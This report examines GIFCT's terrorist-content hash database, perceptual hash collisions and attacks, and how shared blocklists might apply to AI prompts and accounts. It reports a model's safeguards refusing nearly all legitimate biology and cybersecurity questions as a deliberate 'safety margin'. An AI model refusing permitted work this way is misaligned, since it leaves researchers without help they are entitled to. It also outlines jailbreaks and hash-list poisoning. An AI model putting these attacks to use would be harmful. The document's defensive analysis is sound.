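The database contained about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025. These represented about 408,000 distinct items, of which 329,000 were images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. GIFCT counts near-identical copies as one item, so each item had about six hashes on average.

The number of hashes per attack varies widely. One killing in Udaipur, India, in June 2022 accounts for 119,764 hashes, about 5 percent of the whole database, while a bank shooting in Louisville, Kentucky, accounts for three. An attacker live-streamed a stabbing near Moscow on 16 December 2025, and members had added 6,652 hashes for it by the end of the year. Members have to move quickly because people keep re-uploading altered copies of such videos. But if a member mistakenly listed a widely copied video, somebody would have to find and remove every one of its hashes to correct the mistake.

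GIFCT had 39 members by then. Seven had joined during the year, including Anthropic, and X (formerly Twitter) had left. GIFCT names 23 companies and services that have connected to the database or are connecting to it, and Anthropic is not among them. The listed companies and services mainly deal with user uploads. The database in its present form is less useful to a chatbot company, because most of what passes through a chatbot is newly written text and the database contains almost no text.

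### Feedback from other members

Since 2019, members have been able to record whether they agree that a hash belongs in the database and has the right labels. Every member with access can see this feedback. A company usually gives feedback after it finds a match on its own platform, looks at the material, and questions the entry. It can't see the contributor's original, only the matching material on its own platform.

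This is an advantage over most spam blocklists, whose users can't inspect the message that led to an entry. A cautious member can also ignore a hash that another company has disputed. But members rarely use the feature.

| Date | Hashes in the database | Hashes with feedback | Feedback that disputed inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2.1 million | 34,014 (1.63%) | 6% |
| End of 2023 | 2.3 million | About 45,000 (2%) | Less than 0.01% |
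| End of 2024 | 2.3 million | About 2% | No figure; "vast majority" agreed |
| End of 2025 | 2.4 million | About 2% | No figure; "vast majority" agreed |

The contributor's own declaration does not count as feedback here. About 98 percent of the hashes therefore have no recorded opinion from any company except the one that contributed them.

By GIFCT's figures, members disputed the inclusion of about 2,040 hashes in 2022 (6 percent of 34,014) but fewer than five in 2023 (less than 0.01 percent of 45,000). GIFCT (2024) did not explain the fall. Members may have removed most of the disputed hashes, or GIFCT may have begun to count disagreements differently. For 2023, it reported for the first time that 5 percent of hashes with feedback, or about 2,250, had disputed labels, which is close to the number whose inclusion members had supposedly disputed the year before.

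GIFCT attributes most disagreements about inclusion to differences between companies' policies, or to different views on whether a terrorist organisation produced the material, so a dispute does not prove that an entry is false. Two companies can also agree on a false entry if they apply the same vague definition.

In 2024, a working group on the database identified barriers to members giving feedback. GIFCT promised to address them and to find ways to measure progress, but a year later the share of hashes with feedback was still about 2 percent.

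### Why agreement on 2 percent gives no error rate

GIFCT warned in 2022 against concluding from the feedback that nearly all the hashes are correct. Members had not sampled the hashes evenly, so GIFCT said that extrapolating to the full database would not be methodologically sound.

The difficulty is easiest to see by separating the hashes that have feedback from those that don't. If *r* is the share of hashes with feedback, *a* is the share of those that are wrong, and *b* is the share of the others that are wrong, then

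share of all hashes that are wrong = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

Only 2 percent of hashes have feedback (*r* = 0.02), so the database's overall error rate depends almost entirely on *b*, the error rate among the rest. The feedback provides no direct evidence about *b*. Suppose that every hash with feedback is correct. The database would then contain about 2,400 false entries if 0.1 percent of the others were wrong, and about 118,000 if 5 percent were. Both figures are consistent with the published feedback.

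The 48,000 hashes with feedback, 2 percent of the 2.4 million, would be a very large sample if GIFCT had drawn them at random. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a random sample contains no errors, the true error rate is below 3 divided by the sample size, with 95 percent confidence. A random sample of only 3,000 hashes with no errors would therefore suggest an error rate below 0.1 percent.

Members comment on hashes that match something on their platforms and that somebody has time to examine, so the feedback is not a random sample of the database. Material that circulates widely will get more attention than an obscure video in a language few reviewers understand, which probably makes the database look better than it is. But reviewers may also be more likely to comment when something looks wrong, which would make it look worse. Near-identical copies also inflate the count, since the 34,014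 hashes with feedback in 2022 represented only about 9,000 distinct items.

Despite its own warning, GIFCT also reported that disputed hashes made up about 0.097 percent of the whole database. The arithmetic is correct, but reading the result as an error rate treats more than 2 million hashes without feedback as if someone had approved them.

Even a reliable error rate for the entries would miss some of the harm. A correct hash can still match an innocent image, or match the intended video in a documentary that a company should have left up. GIFCT's published feedback does not measure how often members wrongly remove content after a match.

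### The 2022 sampling review

To get better evidence, GIFCT asked several members in 2022 to draw random samples of the hashes they had contributed and compare them with the taxonomy. GIFCT could not do this itself because it had no access to the original material.

Members sampled hashes of material from organisations on the UN list, hashes added in response to particular attacks, and hashes that another member had disputed. They reported no significant quality errors and found that the vast majority of the hashes belonged in the database and had suitable labels. The hashes from attacks were as accurate as those from listed organisations, which is mildly reassuring because companies add hashes in a hurry after an attack.

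The members corrected "a very small number" of wrong labels and removed an even smaller number of hashes that did not meet the taxonomy. According to GIFCT, all the material behind the removed hashes had some link to terrorism, and the decisions were close. In some cases, a company's policy had changed since it added the hash, or violent groups had begun to use the material differently.

GIFCT did not publish how many members took part, how many hashes they examined or how many mistakes they found, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate or judge its uncertainty. The members also checked their own work because only they could, and a reviewer who shares the original reviewer's training and policies may well repeat the original mistake.

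GIFCT also reported that errors were only slightly more common among hashes with feedback than among those without, and took this as support for the feedback tool. But the members had deliberately sampled hashes that another company disputed, which should contain many more errors if disputes are a good guide to mistakes. The small difference may mean that most disputes reflect different policies, as GIFCT believes, or that contributors usually uphold their own decisions when they review them.

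In 2019, Just Security asked for an ongoing third-party audit of error rates, with access for researchers to the material behind the hashes. The 2022 exercise was a useful internal check but did not meet that request. The non-profit consultancy BSR has suggested publishing two counts for a separate programme in which technology companies share signals about child sexual abuse: unsubstantiated signals and accounts that companies removed by mistake. GIFCT's annual figures on the database include neither count.

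### Removing a hash after the original has gone

A contributor can remove a hash if it decides that the hash does not belong. Other members see the removal the next time they access the database. Contributors may remove a hash after a routine review, after feedback from another company, or because the meaning of the material has changed.

However, the contributor may no longer have the original. Companies usually keep removed material for a limited time, partly so that the user can appeal, and then delete it to comply with privacy law. The hash can stay in the database for years after that. In the 2022 review, members found that they no longer had the originals for a small percentage of the hashes.

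GIFCT's general policy in 2022 was to leave such hashes in place so that members could still catch new copies. But one member that re-examined some of its entries that year removed those it could no longer check, "out of an abundance of caution". GIFCT now lists the loss of the original as one reason members may choose to remove a hash. Keeping the hash may preserve a mistake that nobody can detect, while removing it may let a real execution video back onto the platforms.

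A hash can sometimes be checked even after the original is gone. If someone uploads the same video again, the company that finds the match can look at it and give feedback. This works for popular material but not for something that only one person ever posted. The company also has to review the upload before deleting it.

The problem gets worse when a contributor leaves. X was a founding member and presumably added many hashes before it withdrew in 2025. None of the remaining companies has the original material behind those hashes unless it found the same material on its own service.

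Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021), in *Human Rights Assessment*, considered the more direct solution of keeping a repository of the material tied to the hashes, so that auditors could compare an entry with its source years later. But a central collection of terrorist propaganda would be a serious security and privacy risk. As of its report for 2024, GIFCT still stored no source material, which it presents as a protection for users.

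### START's recommendations

In 2024 GIFCT commissioned a broader review through its Hash Sharing Working Group. The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre, ran the group, which included member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups* set out a plan for about five meetings to examine the inclusion criteria, identify gaps and suggest ways to expand the criteria.

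START then wrote a report on the state of the database, how members used it and how well it worked. GIFCT (2025) said the review produced concrete recommendations on transparency and accuracy, and that GIFCT would implement them throughout 2025. The group consulted members and experts, but GIFCT's descriptions mention no new test of individual hashes, so the review does not appear to have filled the gap that the 2022 sampling left.

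There is some evidence that GIFCT has acted on the working group's findings. GIFCT's *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts* says that these findings, among others, informed the design of Compass, a website where members can find GIFCT's resources. GIFCT has also planned a new group for 2026 to discuss how members share signals and how to refine the database. It intends the group to cover audio analysis, users' movements between platforms and the sharing of web addresses. These topics mostly concern catching more material.

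Signs of progress on accuracy are harder to find. GIFCT's 2025 report still refers readers to the December 2022 taxonomy and gives no new sampling results. After the human rights assessment, GIFCT published a list of recommendations and its progress on each. Its 2025 account of the database has no such list for START's recommendations, so outsiders can't readily tell which ones it has carried out.

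### Documented mistakes and feared ones

The clearest false entry that GIFCT has described was a music video. In 2022, a company questioned two hashes that a different company, a GIFCT member, had added, and that member reviewed the material again. The video was not violent, graphic or explicit and did not fit the taxonomy, so the member removed the hashes. GIFCT did not disclose how long they had been in the database or whether any company had deleted the video because of them.

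This case shows that harmless material can enter the database and that feedback can lead to its removal. The case and the few errors found in the sampling review make up most of what GIFCT has documented about false entries. GIFCT attributes none of these mistakes to deliberate poisoning.

Critics have better evidence of mistakes by platforms that relied on automated tools. After the Christchurch attack, YouTube suspended human review to remove copies of the video faster. The company's chief product officer acknowledged that this also removed news reporting and other valuable material, according to Just Security. The mistake occurred at the action stage, since a copy of the attacker's video in a news report is a correct match. The case also shows that a company may drop human review in an emergency, when the number of shared hashes is growing fastest.

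The Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses, reported that YouTube's automated tools had removed more than 100,000 of its videos. Just Security used the case to illustrate what might happen as companies rely more on GIFCT's database, but did not show that GIFCT's hashes had caused the removals. YouTube has other automated tools, so the case is evidence about automatic removal in general.

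A violent group's film of its own crime can be both propaganda and evidence. If the film's hash works as intended, it may help several companies remove the film before an investigator has saved a copy. Allison-Hope and her co-authors recommended that GIFCT advocate a legal exemption for companies that store removed material as possible evidence. GIFCT responded with a working group's report on data protection and access, and in 2022 described the discussions as ongoing.

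Allison-Hope and colleagues also warned that members might remove too much content, and that counterterrorism focuses disproportionately on Islamist groups. GIFCT commissioned and paid for their assessment, but their employer, the consultancy BSR, kept editorial control. They spoke to about 40 individuals and organisations outside GIFCT's membership. Their assessment looked mainly to the future and did not examine individual members' past actions, so it identifies risks but does not measure them.

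GIFCT has accepted the point about bias, saying that the original taxonomy, which relied on the UN list, filled the database with Islamist material and that it widened the rules partly to correct this. In 2022, only about 1,000 hashes, or 0.05 percent of the total, had an ideology label, and 96.56 percent of these were labeled as Islamist extremism. That is too few hashes to establish the balance of the whole database. Even if the balance were known, it would not show how often Muslim users lose legitimate posts, which is what the critics fear.

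Allison-Hope and her co-authors describe GIFCT as "one step removed" from the effects on users, because its members decide what to delete. Spam blocklist operators make much the same argument about mail administrators. This is a fair description of who makes the final decision, but because each company decides for itself, information about mistakes is scattered among them. The 2021 assessment recommended that GIFCT work with outside groups to develop measures of how members use the database. The next year, GIFCT listed this recommendation for further consideration.

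Some critics want members to remove more. The Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* argued that even small companies could remove known terrorist material with enough support. Its example was JustPaste.it, a text- and image-sharing site that had one employee. With technical help from Facebook, the site took about a month to prepare for removals through the database.

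The same example suggests why human review may be hardest to provide where the database is most useful. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) summarises a discussion from the same year in which participants warned that smaller platforms have less capacity to examine the material behind shared signals. One participant nevertheless thought that not using such databases would probably do more harm, especially to children. Unlike a large company, a site with one employee can't hire specialists who know one group's propaganda from another's, so it has a strong reason to trust the contributor's label.

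## How innocent images match valid entries

Even if every hash on a list is correct, an innocent image can match one of them. Researchers have studied how often this happens by accident and how easily someone can cause it on purpose.

### Why image hashes are approximate

Changing one pixel of an image completely changes its cryptographic hash. Accidental matches are therefore practically impossible, but anyone can get a listed image past the check by resizing it or saving it again. A perceptual hash tolerates such edits because it is based on the image's visible features, so similar-looking images get similar hashes.

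PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019 and GIFCT's members use, produces a 256-bit code for each image. To compare two images, a company counts the positions where their codes differ. Copies of the same image usually differ in few positions, while unrelated images differ in about half.

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, is the standard tool for finding known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). As Steinebach (2024) explains in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, PhotoDNA gives each image a code of 144 bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. The numbers record how brightness changes in 36 overlapping parts of a shrunken, grey version of the image. The usual way to measure the distance between two codes is to square the differences between their numbers, add them up and take the square root.

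The matching threshold is the largest distance a company accepts as a match. Raising it catches more altered copies but also makes unrelated images more likely to match. Steinebach tested PhotoDNA on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. After he trimmed nine rows and columns of pixels from each photo, only about 16 percent still matched their originals at a threshold of 150. At 225, about 96 percent did, but 0.3 percent of the photos now also matched a different one.

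A collision is a pair of different-looking images whose codes are equal or within the threshold. Some collisions are unavoidable because there are far more possible images than codes. Tolerating small edits makes them much more likely, since each entry then matches every nearby code as well as its own. Microsoft has not published the threshold or distance measure it uses for PhotoDNA, so outside researchers have to choose their own.

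### Images altered to match a chosen entry

A second preimage is a different image that matches the hash of a given image. It is harder to produce than an ordinary collision, in which any two images may match, but it is more useful to an attacker, who could get someone's account flagged by sending them a harmless-looking picture that matches a listed one.

*Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) showed that a photo can be altered to match another photo's hash under both PDQ and PhotoDNA while its original subject stays recognisable. The researchers tried this on 30 random pairs of photos. With PDQ they succeeded for all 30 pairs. With PhotoDNA they succeeded for 17 pairs in their main run and 27 with the best version of their method. The attacks took three to four hours and required only the target's hash, not the photo itself.

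How serious this is depends partly on the thresholds, which Prokos and colleagues set themselves. They measured the distances among 157 unrelated photos and chose values just below the smallest, which gave 90 for PDQ and 1,800 for PhotoDNA. The 157 photos make only about 12,000 pairs, too few to reveal rare errors. The PhotoDNA threshold is a plain sum of the differences between the 144 numbers, so it is not comparable with Steinebach's 150.

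For PDQ, a threshold of 90 is far too loose for a large blocklist. Even if the codes of unrelated images were random, about one pair in 850,000 would be within 90 of each other. With 400,000 entries, more than a third of all uploads would match an entry by chance. Prokos and colleagues also produced exact PDQ matches, which would pass any threshold, but those pictures were full of visible noise. With PhotoDNA, they reduced the distance to 342 in one case with only slight damage to the picture.

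Prokos and colleagues also describe a way to poison a list. An attacker could take an image that really does break the rules, alter it so that its hash matches a chosen innocent picture, such as a political campaign image, and get it onto the list. A reviewer who checked the entry against its original image would approve it, but anyone who shared the campaign image would trigger a match. The researchers did not try this on a real list.

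Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, argued that such attacks look stronger than they are because researchers have ignored attackers' practical limits. They allowed less distortion of the image, required a closer match, and let the attacker compute only about 5,000 hashes per image. They reported that Prokos and colleagues had used about 2 million for PhotoDNA and 600,000 for PDQ. Under these limits, Madden and colleagues failed to make any of their 100 test images match a chosen code in PhotoDNA, PDQ or Apple's NeuralHash.

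However, their paper is mainly about evasion, in which someone alters a listed image so it no longer matches. The most successful method got 1 percent of images past PDQ, 28 percent past NeuralHash and 92 percent past PhotoDNA. The limit on the number of hashes is also realistic only if the attacker has to go through a company's server, but researchers have been running a leaked copy of PhotoDNA on their own computers for years.

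A newer paper largely supersedes this reassuring result for PhotoDNA. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs were identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. The researchers used weaknesses in the function's structure to produce exact collisions and second preimages in seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates close or equal to 100 percent. A company could not exclude these exact matches by lowering its threshold. The security news site CyberInsider reported that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use.

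### Unaltered faces that collide

Collisions also happen without an attacker. Apple introduced NeuralHash in 2021 as part of a plan to check photos for known CSAM as iPhone users uploaded them to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple dropped the plan after strong criticism, but the software is still on its devices.

A NeuralHash code has 96 bits. If every code were equally likely, someone would have to hash about 2^48 (281 trillion) images before two of them had the same code. The number is much smaller than 2^96 because each new image can match any of the earlier ones.

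In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found the first collision between unaltered face photos after about 2^16 images, or roughly 70,000. They hashed 202,599 celebrity photos and found 12 pairs of clearly different pictures with identical codes. They also tested blurred photos, because people who share abuse images may blur faces to hide the perpetrators. Heavy blurring raised the number of collisions to 270.

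With PhotoDNA, the unblurred photos produced one collision at a threshold of 150, after about 131,000 images. At 175 they produced 32 collisions, the first after about 25,000 images. Steinebach had recommended a threshold between these values because he saw no collisions at that threshold, either among the cheerleader photos or between 600 random photos and a general collection of 160,000. But he had warned that photos from the same series can collide and that larger lists might need a stricter threshold.

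A stricter threshold misses more images that should match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel identified at least 4,629 photos in the celebrity collection that should match another. PhotoDNA missed about 24 percent of the expected matches at a threshold of 150 and 18 percent at 175. NeuralHash missed about 65 percent when the researchers accepted only identical codes. These figures may understate how well the hashes find copies, because the researchers also expected matches between separate photos of a person in a very similar pose.

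The face collisions happened because much of a NeuralHash code is predictable when the picture is a face. Each of the 96 bits was a one about half the time in photos without people, but in face photos, each of 30 bits was a one less than 35 percent or more than 65 percent of the time. That bias alone would have lowered the expected number of images before a collision only from 2^48 to about 2^43.5. But many of the bits also tended to change together, so they repeated information already in other bits. Portraits have much the same layout, which probably explains both effects.

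Apple told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it had reproduced all their results and was investigating solutions. They describe their discussions with Microsoft as constructive and say their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use. They also tested an updated NeuralHash that Apple released around the end of 2023, which again produced 12 collisions among the unblurred faces, and more than 1,000 among the heavily blurred ones.

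### How many false matches to expect

A collision between two celebrity photos does no harm unless one of them is on a blocklist. To estimate how many innocent uploads would match an entry, one can treat the hash as a perfectly random code of *b* bits, where *b* is the length at which random codes would collide as often as the real ones do. This effective number of bits may be much smaller than the actual length of the code. Then

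expected false matches = entries × uploads / 2^*b*

Suppose a list has 400,000 entries, about the number of distinct items in GIFCT's database, and people upload a million innocent images. The company should expect about 93 false matches with 32 effective bits and practically none with 96.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated the effective number of bits for faces. Dwyer's *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions* (2021) covers more general photos. He searched 1.43 million images from ImageNet, a large public collection, and found two pairs of different pictures with the same NeuralHash code. Five years later, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel described their own NeuralHash collisions between unaltered images as the first.

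| Hash and test images | Effective bits | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, if its codes were perfectly random | 96 | Practically none |
| NeuralHash, ImageNet photos | About 39 | Fewer than 1 |
| PhotoDNA, faces, threshold 150 | 34.2 | About 20 |
| NeuralHash, faces | 30.7 | About 230 |
| PhotoDNA, faces, threshold 175 | 29.2 | About 650 |
| NeuralHash, heavily blurred faces | 26.0 | About 6,000 |

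The last column gives the formula's result for the same 400,000 entries and million uploads, assuming that all of them are images of the kind tested. Some of the figures are very uncertain. The one for PhotoDNA at 150 is based on a single pair of photos. GIFCT holds about six hashes for each distinct item, which could multiply the false matches by up to six, though near-identical copies would often match the same innocent images.

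Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report more alarming projections, such as a false positive rate of about 5 percent for NeuralHash with 100 million unblurred faces, meaning that about 5 percent of the images would collide with at least one other in the collection. If a company instead compared uploads with a list of 400,000 faces, about 0.02 percent of the uploads would match wrongly.

Official accuracy claims are far more optimistic. In 2023 the European Commission put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA, but found no explanation there of how he got it. The same figure appears in the requirements that Farid, Microsoft and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of CSAM in the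 United States, drew up in 2008. It may therefore have begun as a design target that people later repeated as a measurement.

It is also unclear what the figure measures. If it is the chance that two unrelated images match, the face test at a threshold of 150 came fairly close, with one collision in about 20 billion pairs. But the 2008 requirement concerned the chance of misclassifying an image, and a company compares each image with its whole list. At the test's collision rate, about 1 innocent face in 50,000 would match a list of 400,000 faces, a million times the official rate.

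### Why the rate for faces does not apply to every image

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran the same test on photos without people and found no collisions with either NeuralHash or PhotoDNA. Dwyer found two NeuralHash collisions among 1.43 million ImageNet photos, so a random pair of those photos was about 300 times less likely to collide than a pair of faces.

Apple (2021) also found few false matches when it compared images with NCMEC's list. There were three among 100 million photos that were not CSAM and none among about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. But the privacy research group Open Privacy objected that outsiders knew nothing about what the 100 million photos showed, and that NeuralHash might not treat all images alike. The later results for faces support this objection.

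The face rate applies only when the upload and the entry are both portraits. If a fifth of the uploads and a fifth of the entries were portraits, only 4 percent of comparisons would be between two portraits. The 230 false matches in the table would then fall to about 9, plus perhaps one from the other comparisons if those had the same false match rate as ImageNet photos.

The celebrity photos are also unusually similar to one another. Most show a single face from the front, and more than 70 percent of the people in them are white. A more varied set of faces might collide less often. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to real CSAM for help testing this, but had received no positive response by the time they submitted their paper.

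But some kinds of images might collide even more often than faces. Propaganda pictures from one group may share a logo, colour scheme and layout, and news reports about that group may share them too. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel left other categories for future work. To learn its own error rate, a company has to compare its users' images with the list it uses.

### Defences at the matching stage

Apple's plan for NeuralHash is the most fully documented attempt to keep false matches from harming users. It set a rule for adding hashes to the list, kept the list secret, and required a minimum number of matches, a check with a second hash, and human review. Apple never carried out the plan, so there is no record of how well these defences would have worked together.

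Apple intended to encrypt the list so users could not read the hashes on their own phones. This would hinder an attacker who needs to know a hash to match it. But as Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* points out, anyone who has a listed image and the algorithm can compute the hash themselves. Secrecy is probably harder to maintain when dozens of companies share a list, and it does not prevent accidental collisions. It also keeps outsiders from testing how many innocent images the list would match.

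The minimum number of matches protects users against accidental ones. Apple would have learned nothing about an account's matches until there were about 30. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains how Apple arrived at this number. Apple assumed one false match per million photos, over 30 times the rate in its own test, and a photo library larger than any user's. It then chose a minimum that kept the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion.

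If errors are independent, this leaves a very large margin for most people. On Apple's assumption, someone with a million photos would have one false match on average, and the chance of reaching 30 would be about 1 in 10^33. The margin is smaller for faces. Suppose an account contained 100,000 portraits and the list consisted of 400,000 portraits. At NeuralHash's rate for unblurred faces, the account would have about 23 false matches on average and a 9 percent chance of reaching 30. An account with 10,000 portraits would have about two false matches on average and practically no chance of reaching 30.

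Requiring a minimum number of matches is much weaker against deliberate attacks, because someone who can make one matching picture can make 30. It is also unsuitable when a company needs to act on a single upload, such as a copy of a live-streamed killing.

Apple also planned to check matching images with a different perceptual hash on its servers and send only those that matched again to human reviewers. If the two hashes' errors were unrelated, a second hash with only 10 effective bits would reduce 93 false matches to about 0.1. But if both hashes depended on the general layout of a portrait, they might falsely match the same images. Educated Guesswork could not tell how independent Apple's hashes were and suggested that Apple publish statistics on their overlap. The second hash had to remain secret so that attackers could not design images to match both.

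Human review is the most dependable of these defences against false matches. Anyone can see that a holiday photo is not child abuse, though a reviewer may need expert knowledge to decide whether a song glorifies terrorism. Apple's reviewers would have seen a low-resolution copy of each matching image, and the company would not have closed an account or reported anyone until they had confirmed that the images were CSAM. In a passage quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple argued that this would also make harmless images on the list ineffective, whether added by mistake or under pressure. Reviewers would judge the picture itself and reject the match.

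During review, a stranger looks at a picture that its owner may have meant to keep private. Prokos and colleagues consider this loss of privacy especially serious for encrypted services, which promise that not even the provider can see what users send. An attacker who could cause false matches might use them to find out who was sharing a particular image, even if the reviewers cleared every user.

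Reviewing matches also takes many people on a large service. At 93 false matches per million uploads, a platform that received a billion images a day would have to clear about 93,000 false matches daily. At one minute each, that would take nearly 200 people working eight-hour shifts, in addition to those reviewing the correct matches.

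## What changes when the entries are prompts, accounts or model outputs

A reviewer can usually clear a false image match by looking at the picture. Prompts and accounts are harder to judge, because even when the text or person is exactly the one the contributor listed, the reviewer may not know whether anyone did anything wrong. That often depends on who wrote the text and why, which entries rarely record.

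AI developers have not disclosed how they match shared items, but there are only a few ways to do it, and the errors from each method affect different people.

### Matching text

The simplest entry is an exact piece of text, such as a jailbreak that people copy from a forum, which a company could search for in every prompt. If the jailbreak is several paragraphs long, nearly every match comes from someone who copied it. Some of these people want to break the model's rules, but others are researchers, teachers, or moderators asking a model to explain a suspicious message. A short entry, such as a slang term, also matches prompts from many people who didn't copy it from an abuser and may mean something else by it.

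When a blocklist matches exact text, mistaken entries are easy to diagnose because the same passage triggers the block every time and the prompt works once the user removes it. But abusers can change a few words, so exact matching doesn't stop them for long.

To catch reworded copies, a company can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A language model computes the lists, and texts with similar meanings get similar ones. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

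similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top half of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom half corrects for the size of the numbers. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower when the texts have less in common. A company might choose a threshold of 0.9 and treat every prompt above it as a match.

Lowering the threshold catches more rewordings and more innocent prompts, as loosening it does with perceptual hashes. But two matching prompts, unlike two colliding pictures, can mean the same thing and still come from people with opposite purposes. Someone who asks why a phishing email is so convincing may be training office staff or planning another phishing email. A more accurate embedding would not separate these two uses, because the texts really are similar. People who work on the same subjects as the abusers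 are therefore most at risk. They would get refusals whenever they raised a certain topic, and couldn't tell which words caused them.

Users can also trigger a block with text they didn't write. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the safety checks on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory. A lawyer who uploads 500 pages of evidence could therefore get a refusal because of one page. A record of that refusal would be accurate even though somebody else caused it, as when a spam decoy receives mail from an innocent company's server.

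### Matching outputs and behaviour

A contributor could also list a model's output. A hash database can hold generated images and videos like any others. Text is less suitable, because a model rarely writes the same long passage twice. An exact match with a long output probably means somebody copied it, but a similar output may only mean two people asked related questions. Short outputs, such as a few lines of standard code, appear in many unrelated answers. If one of these were listed by mistake, people whose requests contained nothing suspicious might see an answer stop partway through.

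Behavioural entries describe how someone uses a service, such as how many requests they send, when they send them, and how similar the requests are. Anthropic used patterns like these to recognise distillation campaigns. The innocent users who fit such patterns are mostly people who automate their work, such as a company that sends thousands of similar questions in a short time to test models. The patterns may also transfer badly between services, since traffic that is unusual on a small service can be normal on a large one. An affected user might find their account restricted after weeks of ordinary use, and could not reproduce the problem by resending any single message.

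A company can have a model read the whole conversation instead of counting requests. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each of its conversations right after it responded. Claude recorded the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. With Fable 5, this method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

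These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which may itself be wrong. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were abusive, as in the earlier rarity calculation, fewer than 1 in 100 flags from a method with these error rates would be correct. Such flags can still help decide what reviewers should read first, but a contributor should not copy them into a shared blocklist without review. The one-sentence explanation would be worth sharing because it gives a recipient some of the context that a bare entry lacks.

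### Matching accounts

An account name at one company usually doesn't identify anyone at another, so a contributor has to share something that the person also uses elsewhere, such as an email address, a payment card or a network address. Companies can match these identifiers exactly, but the same person may not have been using them in both places.

An email address usually belongs to one person, but a thief may have taken it over. One payment card may cover a whole family's or team's subscriptions. Blocking a shared or reassigned network address also blocks innocent users, as it does with spam blocklists.

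A name and date of birth can match more than one person. If 30,000 people share a name and were born over a period of 60 years, or about 21,900 days, each of them shares a birth date with about 1.4 of the others on average. This would hardly ever happen to someone with a rare name, so the errors would fall mostly on people with common ones.

A wrong account match does more damage than a wrong text match because it affects everything the person does on the service. The user sees a closed account or a sign-up that fails for no apparent reason, and rewording a message won't help. They may never learn that the suspicion came from another company.

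### When the purpose makes the difference

Security testers, biologists, content moderators and safety researchers have good reasons to write what abusers write. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Debugging malware is prohibited, while taking it apart to see how it works is benign, so two users could paste in the same malicious code and differ only in the sentence they add.

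Organisations hire penetration testers to find weaknesses in their systems by attacking them as a real attacker would. This work counts as high-risk dual use. Anthropic says the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", neither of which appears in the text of a request. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block both testers and attackers until Anthropic has better ways to give access only to people it knows to be legitimate.

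Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the same difficulty in medicine. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and those who developed the blood pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom. Asking users about their purpose helps only a little, because sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

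Content moderators who want a model's help classifying posts have to show it the worst of what people write. Safety researchers write jailbreaks on purpose, and sharing blocklist entries could make their position worse. Anthropic has invited researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. If a researcher found one and Anthropic shared it with other developers, the entry would be correct. But if the researcher then tried the same prompt on another company's model to check for the same weakness, that company would see a known attack and not know about the invitation.

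Anthropic also runs verification programmes that give approved security and life science professionals looser safeguards. Approval at one company does not carry over to another. None of the Forum's three categories of shared information obviously covers telling another company that a user is legitimate.

### How often safeguards refuse legitimate requests

Anthropic said that the safeguards on Fable 5, launched in June 2026, triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure includes correct blocks, so the share of wrongful ones was lower. In most cases when the safeguards trigger, a less capable model answers instead.

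A biologist could hardly use the model for work because it blocked so many requests, though a novelist might never have noticed the safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results from two testing companies. Artificial Analysis found that about 8 percent of the tasks in its 10 tests, mostly science questions, went to the weaker model. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

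Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. It calls the harmless requests it knowingly blocks a "safety margin". Blocking them reduces the number of harmful requests that get through.

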